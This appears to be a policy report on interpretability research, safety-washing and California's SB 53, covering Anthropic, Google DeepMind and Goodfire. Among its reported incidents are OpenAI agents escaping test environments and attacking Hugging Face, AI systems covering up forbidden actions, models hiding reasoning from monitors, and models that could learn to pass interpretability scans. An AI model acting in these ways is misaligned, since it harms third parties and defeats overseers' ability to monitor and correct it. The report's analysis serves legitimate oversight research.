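Suppose a company announced that it could detect any plan to deceive inside its models, though its own researchers had found that the detector often failed. If the claim concerned a catastrophic risk, the state would have a plausible case, because the company's records would contradict the claim. A vaguer claim, such as "we have a deep understanding of how our models think", would be much harder to challenge. The state would have to show that it was misleading about catastrophic risk in particular, and the company could find experts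 to call it reasonable.

The penalty is small for a company of this size. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the Attorney General to sue. It applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on misleading statements but not to this penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

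In the invented example of a developer facing a gate, honest research cost $4 billion, and weak evidence cost $0.1 billion plus a penalty if someone exposed it. If the penalty were a single $1 million fine, weak evidence would cost at most $0.101 billion. The state would have to prove 3,900 violations, each fined at the maximum, to make weak evidence as expensive as the research. Lost customers and lawsuits could cost the developer far more than the fine, but SB 53 does not set those costs.

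### The first attempts at enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

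OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on the point, and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and thought they were not ambiguous at all. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement.

Whoever was right, OpenAI interpreted the rule when the stricter reading would have delayed a release. Anthropic described this "zone of ambiguity" too, but for its ASL-3 safeguards it resolved the doubt by adding protection. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

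A more serious incident followed in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. State officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Yet some of the allegations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped.

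OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The company replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. If they are, and if OpenAI used its assurances to justify continuing its training and tests, those assurances could meet this report's definition of safety-washing.

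The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the defendants $400,000 in total, though it might count misleading statements instead and reach a much larger number. The other remedies are more threatening. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the practices, repay money that people lost, and give up any profits it made from them. An order that restricted testing until OpenAI fixed its safeguards would work much like a gate controlled by a judge outside the company.

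The lawsuit is easier to argue than one about interpretability would be, because a court can compare 80 incidents with 27. There are no such numbers for a claim to understand a model unless the developer has committed in advance to what would count as evidence. SB 53 penalises companies for departing from their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the questions California still has to settle. If the state required developers to state how they would test a claim about a model's internals and what result would disprove it, making a false claim would be much riskier.

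## How interpretability results of 2023 and 2024 were presented to the public and to governments

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told American and British politicians that the AI industry had solved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can see why a model gives the answers it does. The claim was plainly false, but California's ban on misleading statements would not have covered it, because the ban applies to companies that develop frontier models and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor. In May 2024 Anthropic announced some real progress on the problem, and Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, began to suspect the company of safety-washing.

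### The claim that the problem was solved

In a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that safety advocates often pointed to the black-box problem, but replied that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

A month earlier, the firm had sent an open letter to President Biden. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* from If Anyone Builds It, the letter said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and the firm later repeated this to the UK Parliament. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others signed the letter.

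Andreessen Horowitz was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI. Casado compared open-source code to a published paper under peer review. He wrote that thousands of people read the code and find the flaws, which makes "overbearing regulations unnecessary". In its *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a House of Lords committee, the firm added that such regulations could let China take the lead in AI.

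But openly releasing a language model mostly means releasing its parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them what the model will do. Open release does help safety researchers, who can run experiments on the parameters, but it doesn't let thousands of readers spot a dangerous tendency as they might spot a bug. Casado's comparison worked only if someone had solved the black-box problem, so the argument depended on the false sentence.

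The firm did not specify which advances it meant. A likely candidate is a result Anthropic published in October 2023. Its researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder on a toy one-layer language model and found features for uppercase text, DNA sequences and surnames in citations, among other things. The same team later wrote that a major concern at the time was that the method might not work on leading models.

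Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called it "massively against the scientific consensus", according to Lovely's *Lies and deception*. Nanda also said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, who did early work on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the statement "we don't understand how neural networks work" was quite accurate.

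The senators had access to better-informed people. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan alongside Casado. Stella Biderman, who later co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, appears in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

When pressed, Casado admitted that the claim wasn't true. Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the statement he signed, and that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Lovely found the claim still pinned to the top of Casado's Twitter page several months after Casado retracted it. *If Anyone Builds It*, a book strongly critical of AI development, reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

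It is hard to say whether the claim changed any policy. In February 2024 the Lords committee concluded that Britain's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote opportunities (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). That conclusion suited the firm, but there is no sign that the sentence about black boxes led to it.

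### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

By May 2024 Anthropic had shown that its method worked on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized model at the time. They recorded the model's activity at one point about halfway through its layers, where they expected to find abstract concepts and where training an autoencoder took relatively little compute.

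Each autoencoder learned by making the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over the recorded activity:

‖x − x̂‖² + 5 × Σ fᵢ‖Wᵢ‖

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of that feature's contribution when fᵢ is 1. The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The right-hand term penalises heavy use of features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each piece of text with only a few of them. A low total doesn't prove that people can understand the features. The researchers considered it a useful proxy but acknowledged that they had no gold-standard way to judge an autoencoder's quality.

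| Features in the autoencoder | Share that were "dead" | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

A dead feature is one that was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

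To check whether features meant what they seemed to mean, the researchers picked four that looked easy to interpret. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand examples of text that activated each one. Text that strongly activated a feature nearly always matched its description, but text that activated it weakly matched less reliably. On average, 100 random features were also easier to interpret than 100 random neurons.

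The team had more trouble measuring whether a feature becomes active every time its concept appears. This matters at least as much for safety, because a feature that is active only when a model is lying would still be a poor lie detector if it stayed inactive during most lies.

The researchers also steered the model by changing the strength of individual features. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Turning up a feature for scam emails made it write a scam email, which it normally refuses to do. Turning up a feature for sycophantic praise made it flatter a user who claimed to have invented a common phrase.

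Turning up a feature for errors in computer code made Claude report an error in code that had none, and turning it down made Claude predict the output faulty code would have produced without the fault. These results are good evidence that the features influence what the model does.

Templeton and colleagues also made clear that much was missing from the set of features they found. Claude could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60% of them, even with the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended heavily on how often it came up in the training text. They estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with around a billion working features. This makes it less likely that someone looking through a list of features would find a rare and dangerous tendency.

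"Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, reported features connected with deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and backdoors in code. But it warned readers not to infer much from these, since a model may represent the concept of lying without tending to lie. It added that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". It also described one of its own examples, tracing how Claude worked out the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, as somewhat cherry-picked.

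Anthropic was more enthusiastic in its public announcement, which called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". The announcement ended with the main caveats. The features were a small subset of what the model had learned, and finding all of them with the same method would take far more computing power than training the model had. Anthropic also had yet to show that the features could improve safety. Earlier in the announcement, however, the company wrote that it was proud of Claude's "best-in-industry safety profile", a marketing claim that the research had not tested.

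Other publicity was similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet*, written for general readers, presented precise control over a model's behaviour as a future possibility. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) repeated the "first ever" line and said that language models might some day be much easier to understand and control. VentureBeat covered the Golden Gate Bridge example, but also reported that the research was very early and had found millions of features out of perhaps billions.

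### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May, sixteen days before the paper came out, Casper published ten predictions about what it would do, assigning each a probability p. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them in full. When the paper appeared, he gave it 1 − p points for each predicted thing it did and −p for each it did not do.

| Prediction | Probability | Did it happen? | Points |
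|---|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| Researchers steer the model with hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| The autoencoder strips out harmful abilities that nobody had foreseen | 20% | No | −0.20 |
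| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that its training data included | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that its training data did not include | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| Detecting unusual inputs without having seen examples | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| Editing behaviours that nobody had picked to suit the method | 5% | No | −0.05 |
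| Total | | | −0.74 |

Casper's score of −0.74 for the paper is less damning than it sounds. His probabilities for the ten things the paper might do add up to 3.74, which is how many he expected it to do. The paper did three, and the score is the difference. Each item turned out the way he had thought more likely. If the items were independent, his probabilities gave about a one-in-three chance that the paper would do none of the last seven.

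Casper's list is more useful for how it separates the first three items from the rest. He had written beforehand that researchers had already done all three, and that doing them again would not show that sparse autoencoders could compete with other techniques. Several of the remaining items would have required a fair comparison with those techniques. For instance, if the researchers had used an autoencoder to remove a harmful behaviour, he would have wanted to know whether screening the training data worked just as well. But he also said that two of the seven wouldn't really count as interpretability, so it seems harsh to mark the paper down for leaving them out.

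A year later, the question on the prediction market Manifold was whether researchers had publicly achieved at least eight of the ten on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no" in June 2025, after the market's creator invited anyone who disagreed to make their case. Eight out of ten is a high bar, though, and the result doesn't show how many they had achieved.

Casper called the experiments brilliant, but his main technical complaint was that they didn't compare the autoencoder with a proper alternative. They showed that its features were easier to read than neurons, but engineers change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it or using one of several existing editing methods, not by adjusting neurons one at a time. Casper wanted the researchers to take a list of edits drawn up by someone else, make them with the autoencoder, and compare the results with those of other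 methods. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an autoencoder takes a lot of computing power to train before it can be used. Researchers at Google DeepMind later compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods.

Casper also objected to how Anthropic promoted the work. It had not been peer reviewed, and he thought it neglected earlier research on interpretability illusions. He complained that the company and its employees publicised each new result as a breakthrough with some work still to do. The New York Times published an article on the same day as the paper, and he believed Anthropic had arranged this. He was starting to wonder whether the team's research was better explained as practical safety work or as safety-washing meant to impress social media, the press and governments.

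### The replies to Casper

Several readers thought Casper had been too harsh. One pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had never suggested the problem was solved. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, told the New York Times that many challenges remained, although the one that had seemed scariest no longer looked like a roadblock. Anthropic's later statements support this reply. Two months after the paper, Olah published "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and in March 2025 Anthropic wrote that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

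Casper had also suggested that Anthropic's publicity helped to produce the claim in Andreessen Horowitz's letter. Readers replied that the firm was responsible for its own false claim, and one thought it had lied to governments rather than been misled by hype. The dates support them, at least on the 2024 paper, because the firm made its claim months before that paper existed. Only the publicity for the toy model could have contributed, and nobody has shown that the firm relied on it.

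Casper accepted that these points were basically fair and that Olah's team had described the remaining work well. But he thought that when people in government come to believe the problem is solved, someone has to ask where they got the idea. He expected that flat statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" were partly responsible. That sentence is true if it means that some of the features make sense, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that researchers can now interpret large models. Another commenter thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, in case someone with an agenda quotes them. This would be sensible, but it would have done little to stop people who signed a letter without proofreading it.

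The best defence of the paper is that Anthropic ran an experiment that few others could. Before May 2024, it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Outside researchers could test the method's usefulness on small open models, but they had no access to Claude's internals and probably couldn't have afforded the computing power. On this view, it made sense for Anthropic to test whether the method scaled and leave some of the comparisons to others.

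One commenter agreed that the work was useful but shared some of Casper's worries. The commenter thought that others systematically overrated the team's results, and that this was especially unfortunate in a field meant to detect subtle and dangerous failures. The team hoped to eventually rule out deception by going through a model's features, which the commenter thought would probably require much more precise results than anyone had.

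The two sides agreed more on the science than their argument suggests. In January 2025 Casper and Nanda co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey and others, including Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey, who had worked on the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. The paper criticized the field for convenient tasks and missing comparisons, which had been Casper's main technical complaints.

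### How the claims would fare at a gate

Andreessen Horowitz's claim was safety-washing. It went far beyond the evidence, which was at most some progress on a toy model. The firm used the claim to argue that developers should be free to release models openly, though it had no particular model in mind. The firm also invests in AI companies, so it stood to gain from lighter regulation. Some signatories may not have known the claim was false, but that doesn't make it an honest mistake, because it never matched what researchers knew at the time.

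Anthropic's paper was not safety-washing. The company did not use the results to justify a release or to get a model past a safety check. Claude 3 Sonnet had been on sale for eleven weeks when the paper came out, and no decision about it depended on the findings. The paper and the announcement also stated the main limits of the work, so neither went far beyond the evidence. It is still fair to accuse Anthropic of hype, which can mislead people, because the company gained from the publicity and "first ever detailed look" is a generous description of a partial view of one layer.

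Neither case involved an interpretability gate. Andreessen Horowitz wanted something from the governments it wrote to and left out every caveat, while Anthropic's researchers, who were not asking for permission to do anything, listed the caveats themselves. The comparison is only suggestive, because investors and research scientists write differently for many other reasons. Still, admitting that no feature had proved useful for safety did Anthropic little harm in May 2024. If the release of its next model had depended on the paper, the same admission could have lost the company months of sales, and managers would have had a strong reason to ask for softer wording.

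False claims would also be harder to expose at an interpretability gate. Nanda could dismiss the letter to President Biden without seeing anyone's model because the letter was about the state of the whole field. A developer at a gate would make claims about the internals of one unreleased model, so its own employees would be best placed to object.

Casper's list suggests how a judge might deal with this. Before work starts, the judge could publish the tasks that the developer's interpretability methods must accomplish and name the simpler method that each one must beat. The developer could still present its results enthusiastically, but couldn't pass by steering a model with features it had picked itself.

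## Anthropic's 2027 target and the money spent on interpretability without a gate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He published the essay on 24 April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*), eleven months after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic would suffer little except embarrassment if it missed the deadline, so what companies and investors have spent on interpretability since the essay is a rough guide to what the field gets without a gate.

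### What Amodei promised and what he predicted

Amodei compared the tool he wanted to an MRI scanner. A developer would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, correct them with further training, and scan it again. He thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic released its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4, a level whose safeguards Anthropic never fully defined. That would have been close to an interpretability gate, but Amodei did not commit Anthropic to it.

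In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. This is compatible with the 2027 goal only if that goal is much easier, and he did not specify how much easier. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On those dates, a gate that required this level of reliability would delay the most powerful models by three to nine years, unless the gate itself sped up the research.

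The 2027 goal is also hard to test because Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "model problems". A tool that found 60 of 100 planted faults would detect most of them, but it might miss every case of deception. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception.

Some of the progress behind the goal was smaller than it sounded. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of them were in use. The difference hardly affects his argument, because he also wrote that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

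### Why he opposed a legal requirement

Amodei thought it was too early for governments to require such scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He hoped this would show which companies behaved more responsibly and encourage the others to catch up.

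His objection works well against a detailed technical standard, but less well against a law that names an independent judge without prescribing a method. One of Hubinger's critics had suggested a similar approach for company policies.

Amodei wanted more time for interpretability, and hoped export controls on chips to China would provide it. If the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, democracies could "spend" part of it on interpretability before building truly powerful AI. But he wrote in a footnote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, because AI was worth so much money. He thought that only compelling evidence of danger could make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of it.

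Hubinger expected his proposed gate to produce the research, while Amodei expected the research to come first and produce the evidence that would make a slowdown politically possible. If Amodei is right, somebody has to fund years of interpretability research before any gate exists.

In another footnote, which bears on how a gate would operate, Amodei wanted developers to treat interpretability like a hidden exam and to be very hesitant to train production models on its results. Unlike a tumour, a model trained on scan results might learn to look healthy on the scan. Even without such training, a developer that repeatedly scans a model and adjusts it gradually fits the model to the test.

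A developer facing a gate would have a strong incentive to do this. Suppose, for illustration, that a scan wrongly passes a deceptive model 10% of the time, independently for each new version. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The judge would therefore need to know how many versions the developer had tested.

### Reasons to pay for interpretability anyway

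Amodei's main reason for the work was safety, but he also openly gave commercial ones. He said Anthropic would try to use interpretability to create "a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations. He told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves.

He had in mind customers such as businesses in finance and safety-critical work, some of which avoid AI because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, which prevents them from using a model they can't explain. Scientists also have a use for interpretability, because models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins without giving people any biological insight.

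The mortgage rule already works somewhat like a gate, though it restricts one use of a model and not its training or release. It is also easier to satisfy, because a lender must explain why it refused a particular applicant, while a gate on scaling would require a developer to rule out dangerous behaviour that may never have occurred. A lender can also comply by using a simpler model, which does not advance interpretability research. Customers will mostly pay for explanations of ordinary decisions, though some of the methods may carry over to rare and dangerous ones.

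A government could also create an incentive as a customer. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI by counting a lack of understanding against a product when they compare options. An opaque model could still win a contract if it was good or cheap enough, so this incentive would be milder than a gate.

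The Federation of American Scientists memo also calls for federal grants, prizes and tax credits, but does not propose an amount. It notes that national research priorities are meant to cover work industry may neglect because commercial returns are too distant. The procurement proposal has the same difficulty as a gate, because agencies would have to rank systems by how well people understand them. The memo acknowledges that this is currently hard and suggests that the government start developing standard measures.

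### How many people do the work

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff across the field work on reverse-engineering neural networks, one branch of interpretability.

Anthropic's publications give some idea of how much of its research effort goes to interpretability. Of the 232 posts on its *Research* page, 35 (15%) are from the interpretability team, 50 are from the alignment team, and 39 are from the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous abilities. These counts do not measure spending, since one post may describe a week's work and another a year's.

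The team's output has grown. The table counts each year's entries in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the team publishes its technical work.

| Year | Papers and research notes | Collections of small updates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8 |
| 2025, to November | 11 | 7 |

The number of papers and notes roughly doubled in 2025, though no rule required it. Amodei's target can't explain the whole increase, because the team had published four of that year's eleven by the end of April, the month he announced it. Amodei also writes that the founders made interpretability central to Anthropic from the start, before the company had a scaling policy.

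### What investors put into Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up that develops interpretability tools, raised $207 million in three rounds over about eighteen months. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* lists the rounds as $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. The last round valued the company at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

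Anthropic invested in the second funding round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Salesforce's investment arm and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined the third, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it.

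Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the leading explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret, which is that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they run out of neurons. Much of the evidence for that explanation came from InceptionV1, an early image model in which almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense.

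Cammarata blames weak research tools and flaws in that model's design. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding most neurons is not the same as predicting what a whole model will do. But if the hypothesis is correct, researchers could study a model's neurons directly and would have less need for sparse autoencoders. A venture-backed company produced this basic research without an interpretability gate.

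Commercial money can also push research in ways that would make a gate less useful. Longterm Wiki describes a dispute over Goodfire's move to use interpretability to shape models during training, which the company calls "intentional design". Critics ask whether this compromises interpretability as an independent safety check. Amodei's footnote warned developers about the same danger, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire. Customers may well want models shaped this way, but a judge could then put less trust in a scan that relied on the same methods.

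### How this compares with spending on scaling

Spending on computing power is far larger. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years.

| Item | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reverse-engineering neural networks | 100 to 200 | Estimate |
| Yearly cost of those staff | $50 million to $200 million | Guess, assuming $0.5 million to $1 million each for pay and computing |
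| Goodfire's funding, 2024 to 2026 | $207 million | Total of reported rounds, to spend over several years |
| Stargate, yearly average | $125 billion | Announced plan |

At Stargate's planned rate, OpenAI and its partners would take about fifteen hours to spend as much as Goodfire has raised in total. The comparison is rough, because data centres also serve paying customers and Goodfire is only one company. But even ten times the table's highest guess for yearly interpretability spending would be less than 2% of Stargate's planned yearly average.

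These figures support part of the case for a gate, because a developer could transform interpretability research with a tiny share of its scaling budget. One per cent of Stargate's average yearly budget is $1.25 billion, about six times Goodfire's total funding. But the field's few hundred specialists could not spend that much well at short notice. A gate with a distant start date would give universities and companies time to train more people, whereas a sudden one might mostly raise the salaries of existing specialists.

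### Where the target stands in December 2026

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

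The team now focuses on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research into how models think and generalise. Anthropic says on its team page that it has developed ways to put a model's internal activity into plain language.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it down. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. After AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking".

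According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Lindsey's post, the team considers current methods for monitoring a model's internals too unreliable to be the main line of defence, though they can reveal problems that other monitoring might miss. If that summary is accurate, Anthropic is still far from reliably detecting most model problems.

If Amodei's "by 2027" meant the start of the year, Anthropic has less than a month left and will almost certainly miss its target. If he meant some time during 2027, Anthropic could still meet it.

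Anthropic's later public goals were less ambitious. The list it published in May 2026 did not repeat the 2027 target. The closest goal was for interpretability to add something to behavioural tests, and Anthropic retired that goal in October.

The new priorities don't necessarily take Anthropic further from the target, because a team can learn to detect many problems without understanding the whole model. Research into the causes of bad behaviour also serves Hubinger's aim of knowing why training produced a particular model. But this research starts from problems that someone has already noticed, and a strict gate would require evidence about problems nobody has seen.

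### What a deadline without a penalty achieves

Anthropic's other dated safety goals suggest that such deadlines influence its work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says that Anthropic promised a report on data retention by 1 April 2026 and finished it on 29 March. The company then decided not to set the further goal that the report might have led to. It also postponed part of a security project from May to September to free resources for other security work. It later judged that it had broadly achieved the project's aims, although it had not focused on the physical controls it had planned.

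Anthropic had "moderate confidence" in both the interpretability part of its alignment research goal and its goal of building an automated system for finding weaknesses in safeguards. It later retired the alignment goal but completed the automated system almost three months early.

One likely reason is that only the automated system had a clear test, though it may also have been an easier problem. Either way, a clear test gives staff a target and lets outsiders see whether the company reached it.

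Amodei's target has no such test. The target probably helped draw attention and recruits to interpretability, but Anthropic could declare success or let the date pass, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. The company could fix much of this, without attaching a penalty to the target, by publishing a set of planted faults, the share its tools must find and the number of false alarms it would accept.

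### Could these figures show what a gate would add?

Some current spending on interpretability may be preparation for a gate. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that ASL-4 might require interpretability, and Amodei still expected something similar in 2025. If the company hired researchers partly to prepare for such a rule, comparing spending before and after a real gate would understate the gate's effect.

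Growth in the field can lead to the opposite error, which is crediting the gate with researchers who would have joined anyway. Suppose the number of researchers rises from 100 to 150 in the year before a gate and from 150 to 250 in the year after. If the field would have kept growing by 50% a year without the gate, it would have reached 225, so the gate added only 25 of the 100 new researchers. Calculating the real effect would require several years of consistent staff counts, and neither one estimated range nor one start-up's funding can replace them.

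Total spending also wouldn't show a change in what the money buys. Customers pay for explanations they can use now, and Anthropic's team has shifted towards getting results within 18 months. A gate might help more by leading companies to fund slow work on rare failures than by raising total spending, but the evidence would be in project budgets that companies don't publish. Amodei's proposed disclosure rule could help if it required developers to report the staff and computing power they devote to each kind of interpretability, starting several years before any gate takes effect.

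## Google DeepMind's change of interpretability goals

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 the team announced that the method had performed worse than a much simpler one and that it would spend less time on it. By December it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models. The team's results cast doubt on the premise that research can meet the requirements of a strict gate. Its openness about them is evidence against the view that companies always oversell interpretability.

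### The contest with simple probes

Nobody knows a model's "true" features, so researchers could not check an autoencoder's features against them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, writing for the team, reasoned that if the method would one day help with a task as hard as finding deception, it should already help with an easier one. For the easier task, they chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

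Google DeepMind's researchers expected autoencoders to help probes work well on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses all the model's activity at one point, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less likely to do so.

The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as those asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The team tested the probes on 1,014 similar prompts and on 3,850 from other sources, which used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

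Each score below is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activity | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Close to perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
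| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | Less than 0.003 below the linear probe | 0.039 to 0.048 below the linear probe |

The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Judging by the last row, one reason may be that the reconstruction loses information that hardly matters for familiar prompts but helps with new ones.

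Autoencoders did help the researchers clean up their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed several accidental differences like this before the final comparison. This made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, because the linear probe might otherwise have learned to rely on those differences.

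*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage for autoencoders across many datasets, and showed that simpler methods could also find flaws in the data. The paper is not fully independent confirmation of Google DeepMind's findings, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, worked on both studies. But Apollo Research, a separate organisation, also found that linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's researchers, however, found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology.

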